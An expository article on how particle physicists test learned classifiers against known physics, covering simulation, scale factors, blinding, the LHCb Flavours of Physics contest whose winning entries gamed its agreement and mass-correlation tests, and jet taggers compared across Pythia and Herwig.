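# How physicists test learned classifiers against known physics

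## How particle physicists use and test a learned classifier

For several decades, particle physicists have used learned classifiers to help sort the collisions their detectors record. These programs learn from examples, mostly simulated, how to tell one kind of collision from another. Physicists then use them on real collisions, for which nobody can look up the right answer, so they judge a classifier indirectly, by comparing its behaviour with physics they already know. They may run it on real particles they have identified by other means, on the output of a second simulation program, or on data that contain a particle discovered long ago.

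An event is the record of one collision, made up of the tracks and energy deposits that the outgoing particles leave in the detector. Many classifiers work on a smaller unit, the jet, which is a narrow spray of particles from a quark, a gluon or the decay of a fast heavy particle. A tagger is a classifier that classifies jets by the kind of particle they came from.

Particle physicists used learned classifiers before deep learning. Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson (2018), in *Deep Learning and Its Application to LHC Physics*, trace neural networks for tagging jets back to LEP, the electron–positron collider that occupied the tunnel at CERN before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Boosted decision trees, which add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, were later the standard tool for years, and machine learning contributed to the discovery of the Higgs boson. By 2026, neural networks are in routine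 use. ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC, identifies jets from bottom quarks with a transformer network named GN2. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS*, lists the work that relies on such tagging, including studies of the Higgs boson and top quark and searches for new particles, and notes that the other large experiment, CMS, has moved to similar networks. Feresin (2026), in *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries*, describes another use, filtering data in real time, which is necessary because the collider produces far more than computers can handle.

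### Why the labels come from simulation

Bunches of protons cross inside the LHC about 40 million times a second, and at ATLAS in 2023 an average crossing produced 51 proton–proton interactions. The experiment keeps roughly 3,000 events a second. Physicists can't directly observe which process produced an event, because the short-lived particles of interest decay long before reaching most of the detector, and quite different processes can leave the same debris. For example, a pair of bottom quarks may come from a Higgs boson or from a gluon.

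Guest and colleagues give two reasons for relying on simulation. First, physicists choose the process and know the simulator's settings, so every simulated event comes with its true label. Second, no formula exists for the probability of a given detector record under a given theory when the detector has some hundred million sensors. Estimating that probability by brute-force simulation is impractical beyond five or ten dimensions, because if one dimension needs N samples, d dimensions need about N to the power d. A classifier avoids this problem by compressing the record into a single number, whose distribution physicists can estimate with a modest simulation.

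### The simulator, step by step

Pythia and Herwig are two of the main programs that simulate particle collisions. Both divide each collision into stages, from the highest energies to the lowest, and the physics becomes less certain as the energy falls.

The program first simulates the hard collision, in which a quark or gluon from one proton strikes one from the other. It picks the outgoing particles at random, using probabilities calculated with the Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces. The calculation is a series in which each further term is a smaller correction. It needs some measured inputs, such as the strength of the strong force and how a proton's momentum is shared among its constituents. Heavy particles from this stage, such as top quarks, decay almost at once.

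The program next simulates the parton shower (partons are quarks and gluons). The partons radiate gluons, which radiate or split in turn, and the program follows the cascade down to a cutoff energy. The rules come from an approximation to quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and there is more than one reasonable way to make that approximation. Bellm, Bewick and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Herwig 7*, document two different showers within Herwig alone. The program also has to model any scattering between other constituents of the same two protons.

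Below the cutoff the strong force is too strong for the expansion to work. The partons bind into hadrons, the composite particles that a detector can register. No one has derived this step, called hadronisation, from first principles, and the two programs model it differently. In Pythia a string of force stretches between separating partons and breaks into hadrons. Herwig gathers the partons into neutral clusters, which then decay.

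*A comprehensive guide to the physics and usage of PYTHIA 8.3* (Bierlich, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) describes some of Pythia's physics as "rigorously derived from theory" and the rest as models whose parameters come from data. Pythia has on the order of 100 such parameters, and physicists call a particular set of values a tune. According to *Introduction to parton-shower event generators* (2014), most of the freedom lies in hadronisation and the extra scatterings, while the hard radiation follows more closely from theory.

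The last stage is the detector response. A toolkit called Geant4 simulates each particle's passage through the detector material, and the experiment then processes the simulated signals with the same software it uses for real ones. Geant4's models also have adjustable parameters, especially those for hadrons striking nuclei. Genser, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Geant4 Hadronic Models*, fitted some of these parameters to measurements on thin targets and brought the simulation much closer to several of them. For pions produced by protons striking lead, however, the simulated curve had the wrong shape, and no setting of the parameters they had studied so far moved it in the right direction.

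Mismodelling is any difference between simulated events and real events of the same kind. Tuning the simulator reduces it, but mostly by matching one distribution at a time. A network that takes in the properties of every particle in a jet can also use the correlations among those properties, and Guest and colleagues report that some physicists doubt the simulators get these correlations right.

A related danger is that a classifier learns a simulator artefact, a pattern that exists only because of how the simulation was made. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) gives an example. To get enough energetic background jets, ATLAS generates them in separate slices of momentum, which leaves bumps in the momentum spectrum that do not occur in nature. A tagger could learn to treat these bumps as a sign of background, so ATLAS reweighted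 the jets to remove them before training.

### Score, threshold and error rates

A classifier gives each event or jet a score, higher when it looks more like the signal. GN2, for instance, produces four probabilities for a jet: that it contains a bottom hadron (p_b), a charm hadron (p_c), a tau lepton (p_τ) or none of these (p_u, a "light" jet). ATLAS combines them into one number,

$$D_b = \log\frac{p_b}{f_c\,p_c + f_\tau\,p_\tau + (1-f_c-f_\tau)\,p_u},$$

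where the weights f_c = 0.2 and f_τ = 0.05 set how heavily each kind of background counts. The physicists choose a threshold and treat every jet above it as a bottom jet. The efficiency is the fraction of true bottom jets that pass. The mistag rate is the fraction of some other kind that passes by error, and its reciprocal is the rejection. A lower threshold raises the efficiency and lets in more background, so ATLAS fixes five standard thresholds for GN2, with efficiencies between 65% and 90% in simulation.

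To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, physicists often plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all thresholds and report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen signal event scores higher than a randomly chosen background event, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation. An ideal score increases with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event is under the signal hypothesis than under the background one. In a measurement, physicists use the efficiency and mistag rates at the chosen threshold rather than the AUC or the ideal score, and they need the values of those rates for real events.

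### Signal regions, control regions and blinding

Physicists first divide the data into regions. The signal region is where the process they are looking for would appear. A control region contains real events of one well-understood kind and, as far as possible, no signal. *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis* (Baak, Besjes and colleagues, 2014) describes how ATLAS searches use the two together. To estimate the background in the signal region, physicists count the real events in the control region and multiply by the ratio of simulated background in the signal region to that in the control region. If the simulation produces 20% too many background events everywhere, the excess cancels in the ratio. An error that grows from one region to the other does not cancel, so physicists also define validation regions in between, where they can compare the extrapolated background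 with real counts.

They look at the signal region only after that comparison succeeds. This practice, called blinding, guards against adjusting an analysis until it gives the hoped-for answer. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* illustrates the "hidden signal box" method with a search for a rare decay of the neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. The experimenters hid every event in the relevant range of mass and momentum until they had fixed the selection and the background estimate. Physicists usually make the box somewhat larger than the final signal region so that they can also set the region's exact edges without bias. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds that the collaboration must agree beforehand to accept whatever result comes out, with no further change to the analysis.

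Because of blinding, physicists must test a classifier mostly on events outside the region where they will use it. The reliability of these tests depends on how closely those events resemble the ones inside the region.

### Measuring the efficiency on real jets

The simulation is imperfect, but *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* calls it impractical to correct each badly modelled input to the GN2 classifier. The collaboration instead measures GN2's efficiency and mistag rates on real jets, which requires jets it can identify without using GN2.

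Top quark decays supply jets whose type can be inferred without the classifier, because a top quark almost always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson. In *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of $b$- and $c$-jets in $t\bar{t}$ events*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) selects collisions that produced a top quark and its antiparticle, where one W boson decayed into an electron or muon and a neutrino, and the other into two quarks. Without using tagging information, it fits the possible assignments of four jets to the four quarks and keeps the one that best reproduces the known masses of the top quark and the W boson. The jet paired with the electron or muon is very probably a bottom jet, and the share of such jets that score above the GN2 threshold gives the efficiency. The other W boson supplies charm jets, because about a third of W decays contain a charm quark. The measurement is precise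 to better than 2% for bottom jets and better than 5% for charm jets that GN2 misidentifies as bottom jets.

The result is a scale factor, which corrects for the difference between the classifier's efficiency on real events and on simulated ones. The 2026 measurement defines it as the efficiency in data divided by the efficiency in simulation, while the 2024 study of top tagging uses the inverse, so readers have to check which ratio a paper means. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025) also derives scale factors for CMS taggers, using three methods whose results agree within their uncertainties. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the $Z$+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) calls scale factors the "gold standard" for jet tagging, but cautions that they do not remove the need to work out uncertainties.

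Some of that uncertainty is statistical and shrinks as the experiment collects more events. A systematic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge of the detector or the theory, and more data alone does not remove it. ATLAS estimates one such uncertainty in the top-quark measurement by replacing Pythia with Herwig for the shower and hadronisation and comparing the results.

Physicists also use a closure test to check the whole method on a sample whose true answer is known. They might mix a known number of simulated signal events into simulated background, treat the mixture as real data, and see whether the analysis returns that number.

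### An invented example

Suppose 100 real events pass a classifier's threshold and physicists expect 40 of them to be background, leaving 60 signal events. In simulation, 60% of signal events pass, so the physicists divide 60 by 0.6 and conclude that the collisions produced 100 signal events. But if only 50% of real signal events pass, the correct estimate is 60 divided by 0.5, or 120, and the published estimate is too low by a sixth.

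With so few events, the mistake is easy to overlook. A count of 100 fluctuates by about 10, which becomes about 17 after the division, so an error of 20 could easily be due to chance. If the experiment runs a hundred times longer, the physicists infer 10,000 signal events with a statistical uncertainty of about 170. The true number is 12,000, so their estimate is now very precise but still a sixth too low.

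Measuring the efficiency on real signal events of known identity would reveal the problem. It would give a scale factor, data over simulation, of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which corrects the answer to 120. A closure test on the same simulation would not reveal the problem, because the efficiency in that simulation is 60% and the method returns the right number. A plausible final number doesn't prove much either. If the true background were 50 instead of 40, the true signal would be 50 divided by 0.5, which is 100, and the uncorrected analysis would have given the right answer only because its two errors cancelled.

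### Known error rates and sound reasons

The method in the example works the same way whether the classifier picked up the decay of a bottom hadron or a quirk of the simulation program. If it relied on a quirk, a smaller fraction of real events passes than of simulated ones, physicists measure the drop on real jets, and the scale factor corrects for it. Physicists can therefore know a classifier's error rates on real events without knowing whether its scores rest on real physics.

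Nachman (2019) explains in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* why knowing the error rates can be enough for a measurement. Once trained, the network is a fixed function of its inputs, like the formula for the mass of a jet, so the function itself has no uncertainty. Physicists do need to know how its output is distributed for real signal and real background. If they know that, a badly trained network makes the result less precise, because it separates the two poorly, but does not bias it. The result is biased if they have the output distribution wrong, even when the network is very well trained.

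The condition is hard to meet because error rates depend on the population of events. ATLAS measures its scale factors on top-quark events and applies them to many other kinds of searches and measurements, on the stated assumption that the factors do not depend on the process. The collaboration also finds that GN2's simulated efficiency differs significantly between models of how quarks turn into hadrons, and it applies a further correction for each model. Physicists have no real events on which to measure error rates for a particle that nobody has yet observed. What the tagger responds to then matters a good deal, because a tagger that responds to the decay of bottom hadrons is more likely to work on unfamiliar events than one that responds to an accident of the training sample.

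The usual comparisons between data and simulation do little to settle that. Guest and colleagues write that matching score distributions for real and simulated events in a control region gives some validation of the network's function but "no insight into its structure". ATLAS treats the possibility that GN2 relies on "unphysical features of the training sample" as a problem separate from calibration. It addresses this partly by training the network on two side tasks: identifying the origin of each track in a jet, and grouping the tracks that start from a common point. In simulated events, GN2 finds 84% of the tracks that come from bottom hadrons, and 84% of the tracks it assigns to them are correct. The network therefore carries information about the decay that physicists would want it to use, but the side tasks alone cannot show how much the tagging score depends on that information.

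## The LHCb competition in which useless classifiers passed the tests

In an ordinary analysis, physicists judge for themselves whether a classifier behaves well enough on known events. In 2015 the LHCb experiment, which studies particles containing bottom and charm quarks at the LHC, opened one of its classification problems to the public, so it had to turn that judgement into two numerical pass marks. CERN's *Flavours of Physics* announced the contest, which CERN organised with a division of the Russian search company Yandex. Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, hosted it and scored the entries automatically. *"Flavours of Physics" challenge*, the organisers' summary by Likhomanenko, Chrząszcz and colleagues, reports 673 teams and 10,124 entries in three months. The entries in first and third place passed the tests with a mathematical trick that did not help find the decay LHCb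 was looking for.

### A forbidden decay and a mixed training set

Contestants had to pick out decays of the tau lepton into three muons. The tau and the muon are heavier relatives of the electron. Under the Standard Model, this decay should almost never happen. LHCb's latest search for it, *Search for τ−→μ−μ+μ− decays at the LHCb experiment with Run 2 data* (2026), puts the expected branching fraction (the share of taus that decay this way) at around 10⁻⁵⁵. Some proposed extensions of the theory predict 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸, so convincingly observing the decay would be evidence of new physics.

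So far experiments have only set upper limits on the decay's branching fraction. LHCb's search using its first years of data, *Search for the lepton flavour violating decay τ− → μ−μ+μ−* (2014), set a limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ at 90% confidence. This means roughly that a larger branching fraction would have produced a clearer excess of events at least nine times in ten. Blake, Bettler and colleagues, who proposed the contest in *Kaggle challenge from LHCb* (2015), expected further data to lower the limit to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. The Belle experiment in Japan had already reached 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, and Blake and colleagues hoped that better classifiers would make up the difference.

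Physicists recognise a tau candidate mainly by its mass. They use the energies and momenta of three muons to calculate the mass of the particle the muons would have come from. True tau decays give values close to the tau's mass, 1,777 MeV (physicists state masses as energies), while chance combinations of muons spread smoothly over a wide range. The ranges on either side of the tau mass are called the sidebands, and LHCb took the contest's background events from real data in them. Nobody has seen the signal decay, so LHCb had to simulate it. *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics* (Baalouch, Poli and colleagues, 2019), which reused the data, reports 67,533 training events, 62% of them signal, with 58 variables each.

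Because all the signal events were simulated and the background events came from real data, a classifier could get a high score by telling simulated events from real ones. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, name one variable that a classifier could use to do this, a measure of how muon-like the tracks are, which the simulation reproduces imperfectly. LHCb's 2014 search did not offer the same shortcut, because the collaboration trained its classifiers on simulated signal and simulated background.

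### The agreement test

To block the shortcut, the organisers used a control channel, a well-known decay that resembles the signal. The D_s meson, which contains a charm quark, can decay into a pion and a φ meson, and the φ into two muons. The result is three charged tracks from a single point some way from the collision, as in the tau decay. The organisers had both real and simulated examples. They ran each contestant's classifier on both and calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the two sets of scores,

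$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_s \left|F_{\text{sim}}(s) - F_{\text{real}}(s)\right|,$$

where F(s) is the fraction of events that score s or less. An entry had to stay below 0.09.

The fraction of events above a threshold s is 1 − F(s), so the KS distance is also the largest gap in efficiency between real and simulated control decays at any threshold. A limit of 0.09 allows a gap of nine percentage points, which is loose for a rare-decay search, where thresholds are tight. A classifier could pass even if a threshold that kept 10% of simulated control decays kept only 1% of real ones.

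Physicists more often use such a comparison to measure a difference than to pass or fail a classifier. In *Search for lepton-flavor-violating τ− → μ−μ+μ− decays at Belle II* (2024), physicists at Belle II, the successor to Belle, applied their signal-trained classifier to taus that decay into three pions and a neutrino. They chose a threshold that gave the same efficiency for these decays as for the signal, compared the efficiencies in data and simulation, and took the 1.5% difference as a systematic uncertainty.

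### The mass-correlation test

The other entry test addressed a weakness in how physicists estimate background. They fit a smooth curve to the number of events in the sidebands and use it to estimate how many background events lie under the tau peak. This works only if the classifier keeps a similar share of background at neighbouring masses.

Suppose each 10 MeV interval of mass contains 1,000 background events, and a threshold on the classifier's output keeps 1% of them in the sidebands but 3% near the tau mass. The physicists count 10 events per interval in the sidebands, so they expect 10 near the tau mass, but they find 30. The extra 20 look like tau decays even though the data contain none.

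Training a classifier on sidebands can cause this behaviour, because all the signal examples have one mass and all the background examples have others. Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues (2014), in *New approaches for boosting to uniformity*, demonstrated the effect in simulated events of a different decay, into three pions. They trained a standard boosted decision tree on signal and on background from a nearby range of lower mass. The background that survived under the signal peak was about three times the amount expected from the sideband. They warned that a classifier trained with a sideband on each side of the peak could create a false peak close to the real one.

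They also proposed a way to measure such a dependence, and the competition adopted a version of it, the Cramér–von Mises (CvM) value. The organisers divided a sample of events into intervals of mass and compared the scores in each interval with the scores in the whole sample:

$$\mathrm{CvM} = \left\langle \int \left(F_{\text{all}}(s) - F_{\text{interval}}(s)\right)^2 \, dF_{\text{all}}(s) \right\rangle.$$

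The angle brackets mean an average over the intervals. A score unrelated to mass gives a value near zero, and an entry's value had to be below 0.002.

Kaggle used a weighted area under the ROC curve (AUC) to rank the entries that passed both tests. The weights varied along the curve because most of a search's sensitivity comes from thresholds so strict that only about one background event remains.

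Before the contest, Blake and colleagues tried the checks on a few standard classifiers. One that used the mass as an input had a CvM value of 0.062, against 0.006 for the same algorithm without it, and they concluded that the checks would reject "something strange" like this. The CvM limit they eventually set was lower than both values. The classifier that used the mass had a lower, and therefore better, KS distance (0.018 against 0.029), so the agreement test did not help detect the problem. None of these trial classifiers had been designed to beat the tests.

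### Rebuilding the mass and squeezing the scores

In *Data Doping Solution for "Flavour of Physics" challenge* (2016), Vicens Gaitan, a contestant with a doctorate in machine learning from a particle physics experiment, described how to win. The contest data included the three muons' momenta and directions, which are enough to calculate the tau candidate's energy E and momentum p, and from them its mass, since m² = E² − p² in units where the speed of light is 1. The candidate's flight distance and lifetime give another estimate of the mass. A classifier that used only the mass from E and p reached a weighted AUC of 0.9975, because the background sample had a gap in mass exactly where the signal lay.

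Standard software did not find this formula unaided. When Gaitan gave XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees, the variables needed to calculate the mass but not the mass itself, its weighted AUC was only 0.85. The mass is a small difference between two large and nearly equal numbers, an effect of about one part in 2,500 by his estimate, and the trees could not calculate it from the separate variables. Removing the correlations between the variables before training raised the AUC to 0.95. Opening this loophole therefore took a person who knew some physics, although Gaitan warned that a powerful enough algorithm will eventually beat any test that can be beaten.

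He then trained a classifier on the rebuilt mass together with every other variable, including the badly simulated ones. It had a weighted AUC of 0.9999920, but with a KS distance of 0.2226 and a CvM value of 0.0848 it failed both tests by a wide margin. To get it through, he left the classifier alone and replaced each score p, which lay between 0 and 1, with

$$p' = 0.99\,p^{5000} + 0.01\,r,$$

where r is a random number.

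Raising a score to the power 5,000 makes it nearly zero unless it is extremely close to 1. A score of 0.9999 becomes about 0.61, 0.999 becomes 0.007, and 0.99 becomes effectively zero. The highest scores stay in the same order, so the AUC hardly changes. Almost all the other scores become random noise between 0 and 0.01.

That noise lets the classifier pass the tests. The D_s meson is heavier than the tau, so control decays do not have the tau's mass and score well below 1. After the squeeze, real and simulated control decays both receive random numbers from the same source, so their scores have the same distribution. Background events away from the tau mass also receive random numbers, so their scores do not depend on mass. Any remaining dependence is limited to a few intervals near the tau mass, and averaging over all the intervals dilutes it. The new values were a weighted AUC of 0.9999921,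 a KS distance of 0.0088 and a CvM value of 0.0014.

Gaitan called the result "useless for physics". In a real search the background has no gap, and a chance combination of muons with a mass of 1,777 MeV would score about as highly as a true tau decay. The contest's scoring could not reveal this, because the background had the same gap in the scoring sample as in the training sample.

Likhomanenko and colleagues list a related trick. Contestants added a variable that was 1 if the mass lay in a narrow window around the tau mass and 0 otherwise, then adjusted the window's width until the entry passed. The researchers suggest taking the largest CvM value over the intervals instead of the average, which would have caught this.

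### Louppe and Head's three-variable example

Gilles Louppe and Tim Head found a more general way around the agreement test, and their unofficial entry led the leaderboard for about a month. The control decays were in a public file, so contestants could train one classifier to recognise them. They could train a second to separate signal from background, and this one could freely exploit simulator artefacts. The combined program gave a random score to anything the first classifier recognised as a control decay and used the second to score the rest.

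Louppe and Head, in *Classification with a control channel*, used invented data to show that the same thing can happen unintentionally. Each event in their example has three variables. X1 carries no information about whether a real event is signal or background, but it is simulated inaccurately, so it separates simulated events from real ones. X2 does separate signal from background. X3 separates control events from those of the main problem and is otherwise uninformative.

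They generated 2,000 decision trees with randomly chosen splits and at most five final branches. Among the trees with a KS distance below 0.09 on the control events, they kept the one with the highest AUC for separating simulated signal from real background. Its AUC was 0.986 and its KS distance was 0.058, so it was a good classifier by the contest's standards.

Because the data were invented, they could also test the tree on real signal, which is impossible for the tau decay. The tree's AUC on real signal was 0.910, meaning that it ranked a real signal event below a background event 9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a simulated signal event.

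The tree used X1 to recognise simulated signal and X3 to pass the test comparing real and simulated control events. If a tree first splits on X3, it can send most control events down a branch that doesn't use X1, so real and simulated control events get similar scores. The signal and background events go down the other branch, where the tree can split on X1.

### How much a pass is worth

Louppe and Head concluded from this example that passing the KS test "does not tell you anything about" the classifier. They assumed that one can tell control events from training events with high confidence, and that the variables separate simulated signal from background better than they separate real signal from background.

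Both assumptions matter. If the control decay had exactly the same distribution of variables as the signal, in data and in simulation, the classifier could not treat the two differently. The KS distance on control decays would then equal the distance on the signal, so a pass would guarantee that the efficiency for real signal was within nine percentage points of the efficiency for simulated signal. If the simulation did not exaggerate the difference between signal and background, a classifier would gain no false advantage by exploiting that difference.

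Both assumptions were reasonable in the LHCb contest. The rebuilt mass separates control decays from tau decays, and one of the three control tracks is a pion instead of a muon. The data also contained plenty of mismodelling to exploit. When Baalouch and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network without any precaution, its KS distance was 0.19.

But that network failed the test, and so did Gaitan's classifier before he squeezed its scores. These cases count against the strong conclusion. If ordinary training on these data tends to produce classifiers that fail, then passing is some evidence in favour of a classifier trained that way, without using the control decays. The two assumptions support only the weaker claim that some classifiers exploit artefacts and still pass.

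The value of a pass therefore depends on how the classifier was chosen. Louppe and Head say that they found their tree "by chance", but they searched 2,000 trees and kept the best of those that passed. Because they chose only among trees that had passed, their tree's pass was certain and carries no information. The contest selected classifiers in much the same way, with thousands of entries, a published pass mark and a prize for the highest AUC.

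Louppe and Head put the point more carefully in a later version of the talk, *Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier's performance in high energy physics applications* (2016). They wrote that if control events are distinguishable, some classifiers can exploit artefacts and still pass the agreement test, so passing does not rule out that a classifier exploits them. This is correct, and it is reason enough not to use the test to judge classifiers automatically.

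The organisers suggested also comparing a classifier's scores on simulated signal with its scores on simulated control decays. A large difference would show that the classifier treats the two decays differently, so good behaviour on one would be little evidence of good behaviour on the other. This check would have flagged both the random-score recipe and Gaitan's squeeze, but the organisers thought such a metric would be difficult in general to protect from manipulation.

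### Training a classifier to ignore the artefacts

LHCb had foreseen that clever entries might be physically meaningless and offered a separate prize for the most useful one. According to *Physics Prize Flavours of Physics Challange* (Chrząszcz, 2015), physicists from the experiment judged entries by criteria such as simplicity, the amount of computation required and suitability for real use, and in the end gave two prizes of $2,000. Gaitan won one of them for a different method from the one described above.

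He called it data doping, after the practice of adding impurities to a semiconductor. He left out the reconstructed mass and the variables that would make it easy to calculate. He then added simulated control decays to the training set, labelled as "background". Both classes now contained simulated events, so the classifier could no longer reliably identify signal by detecting simulation. After trying different numbers of added events and classifier sizes, he settled on 3,960 events and obtained a weighted AUC of 0.9893, a KS distance of 0.087 and a CvM value of 0.0011.

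This classifier did worse than the useless one on the contest's measures, with a lower AUC and a KS distance ten times as large, only just within the limit. Gaitan described it as "probably good for physics". A stronger claim would be hard to defend, because he had used control decays in training and tuned the method on the KS distance, so passing the KS test was no longer independent evidence. A sufficiently complex classifier could also learn to recognise the added events as D_s decays, label them background, and go on exploiting artefacts in the signal. Limiting the classifier's size makes that less likely.

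The other prize went to Alexander Rakhlin. According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, he trained 20 neural networks on the main problem with all the available variables, then trained another network to adjust their output until the control tests passed. He tuned the adjustment directly on the AUC, the KS distance and the CvM value, and the AUC fell only in the third decimal place. Chrząszcz praised the method for carrying information from the control channel to the signal despite few events and an imperfect simulation. But one would also expect such a small loss of AUC if the adjustment had changed the scores of control decays without changing any reliance on artefacts in the signal channel.

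Louppe and Head preferred to correct the simulation before training. A classifier learns by reducing its average error L over simulated events, but physicists want the error over real events to be small. They can allow for this by giving each simulated event x a weight, the ratio of how common such events are in data to how common they are in simulation. For the tau decay they have no real events from which to calculate this ratio, so they borrow it from the control channel:

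$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x)} \approx \frac{p_{\text{data, control}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim, control}}(x)}.$$

If a certain combination of values is twice as common in simulated control decays as in real ones, simulated signal events with that combination count half as much in training.

Baalouch and colleagues tried domain adaptation, a family of methods for training on one kind of data and applying the result to another. Their network has two outputs. One separates signal from background, and the other is meant to distinguish real control decays from simulated ones. Training changes the shared part of the network so that the first output improves and the second gets worse, which pushes the network to discard information about whether an event is simulated. The KS distance fell from 0.19 to 0.06, and accuracy fell from 88.1% to 84.0%. Because the signal was simulated and the background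 was real, nobody can say how much of the lost accuracy had come from distinguishing simulated events from real ones. Baalouch and colleagues conclude that any signal the network found in real data would directly count as a discovery. A good KS distance on control decays doesn't justify that conclusion, for the reasons Louppe and Head gave.

All of these remedies rest on the assumption that the simulation has the same defects in the control channel as in the signal channel. Gaitan states this as a hypothesis, and Baalouch and colleagues expect it to hold because the same framework produced both samples. Their expectation is reasonable, since both decays leave three tracks from a displaced point in the same detector, and most taus at LHCb come from D_s mesons.

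But the third track in the control decay is a pion, which interacts with the detector differently from a muon. A mistake in simulating the detector's response to muons could therefore affect three tracks in the signal and only two in the control decay. No control channel can show how the energy is divided among the three muons either, because nobody has observed the signal decay. LHCb simulates the signal decay with a uniform distribution over the possibilities that energy and momentum conservation allow, but a new force might well produce a different distribution.

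### LHCb's own search

In September 2026 LHCb published its search for the same decay in data from 2016 to 2018, using two XGBoost classifiers. One rejects chance combinations of tracks, mainly by checking how isolated the three tracks are from the rest of the event. The other rejects pions and kaons that the detector mistook for muons. LHCb trained both on simulated signal and on real events whose mass is 20 to 30 MeV from the tau mass. The shortcut from the contest is therefore still available to the classifiers, and they may have learned some artefacts.

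To see how much harm this could do, consider how the collaboration obtains its result. The branching fraction is

$$\mathcal{B} = \alpha\, N_\tau,$$

where N_τ is the number of signal decays among the selected events and α is the branching fraction that would correspond to a single selected decay. A faulty classifier could spoil the result by making the background estimate wrong, which changes N_τ, or by making the efficiency wrong, which changes α.

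The background estimate comes mostly from real events that have passed the classifiers. LHCb sorts these events into 16 bins by their two classifier scores and drops the least sensitive bin. In each remaining bin, it fits the mass distribution in the sidebands and extends the curve under the tau peak. The fit includes separate terms for two kinds of charm-meson decay, whose shapes come partly from simulation. It leaves the number and slope of chance combinations, the largest source of background, free in every bin. If an artefact causes more chance combinations to pass, the extra events also appear in the sidebands and raise the estimate.

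This protection fails if the scores depend on mass in a way that produces a false peak. Neither classifier takes the mass as an input, and LHCb observed 1,451 events in the signal region, close to the 1,444 ± 17 background events it expected. A false peak would have appeared as an excess. The fit would then have counted some background as signal and weakened the upper limit, so this kind of fault is more likely to cause a false discovery than an overconfident limit.

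LHCb relies more on the control channel to determine the efficiency. It measures the tau decay relative to the same D_s decay that the contest used, but it applies the classifiers only to the tau candidates, so their efficiency does not cancel in the comparison and has to come from simulation. The collaboration first uses decision trees to reweight the simulation until D_s decays match the data in their kinematics and in the number of tracks per event, a technique that Likhomanenko and colleagues had listed among the promising ideas from the contest. It then corrects the muon-identification variables. Small differences remain between the classifiers' scores on real and simulated D_s decays, and LHCb uses the ratio between data and simulation as a further correction. The 2014 search used a similar method and added a 2% uncertainty for the remaining differences.

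Suppose the classifiers did learn an artefact, so that fewer real tau decays pass than simulated ones. If D_s decays are affected in the same way, the corrections account for the loss, as scale factors do for jets, and the limit is weaker but still correct. If the artefact affects only the tau decay, the corrections miss it and the published limit is too strong. The limit is inversely proportional to the efficiency, so if a 10% loss went undetected, the limit should be 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ instead of the published 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. The uncertainty on α is already about 11%, mostly from measured branching fractions and production rates, and LHCb finds that all its systematic uncertainties together change the limit by only a few percent.

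The contest was ruined because contestants could submit an entry, look at its score and try again. LHCb's analysts guarded against this problem by blinding their own analysis. They hid all events within 20 MeV of the tau mass until the end, so they could not tune their classifiers on the result, but blinding does not remove artefacts.

The search found no sign of the decay. Its upper limit on the branching fraction is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ at 90% confidence, close to the 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ that LHCb expected without a signal and equal to Belle II's limit. At that branching fraction, the three years of data would contain about 47 selected tau decays. The limit still depends on simulation for the things that D_s decays cannot check, especially the response to a third muon and how the three muons would share the tau's energy.

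## Jet taggers tested on a second simulator

LHCb's control channel could not show how a classifier treats the forbidden tau decay itself, because nobody has real examples of that decay. A second simulator can supply examples of any process, observed or not, with a true label for every event. Physicists train a classifier on events from one program, run it unchanged on the same kind of events from another, and compare its efficiency, mistag rate or AUC on the two. Because both samples contain the same process, a gap larger than the statistical error comes from differences in how the two programs model it.

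The gap in a tagger's performance between the two simulators shows how much that performance depends on modelling choices that experts make differently. It does not measure the tagger's error on real jets. If the training simulator is the more accurate of the two, a tagger with a large gap may still work well on real data.

### What Pythia and Herwig do differently

Pythia and Herwig can start from the same hard collision but simulate the shower differently. *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (van Beekveld, Bothmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic shower procedure. The program calculates the probability that nothing radiates between a high scale and a lower one, uses a random number to pick the scale of the next emission, and repeats until it reaches the cutoff.

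Pythia orders emissions by transverse momentum, so the hardest come first. Herwig's default shower orders them by opening angle, so the widest come first. Ordering by angle accounts for an interference effect in which pairs of partons linked by colour, the charge of the strong force, emit low-energy gluons jointly. This suppresses radiation at angles wider than the one between the two partons. Pythia gets a similar effect by letting linked pairs radiate instead of single partons. Each program also needs a rule for how the other partons recoil from an emission, and the theory allows many such rules.

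The hadronisation models have less in common. Pythia's string breaks when a new quark–antiquark pair appears along it, and heavier quarks appear less often. The program then splits hadrons off the ends of the string one at a time. Each takes a fraction z of the remaining momentum, with probability

$$f(z) \propto \frac{(1-z)^a}{z}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{b\,m_T^2}{z}\right),$$

where m_T combines the hadron's mass with its momentum across the string, and physicists fit a and b to measured hadron spectra. Herwig instead forces every leftover gluon to split into a quark and an antiquark, groups neighbouring quarks and antiquarks into clusters, and breaks up the heaviest clusters. Each remaining cluster usually decays into two hadrons, mostly in random directions. The original cluster model had two free parameters, and Herwig's version has about 30.

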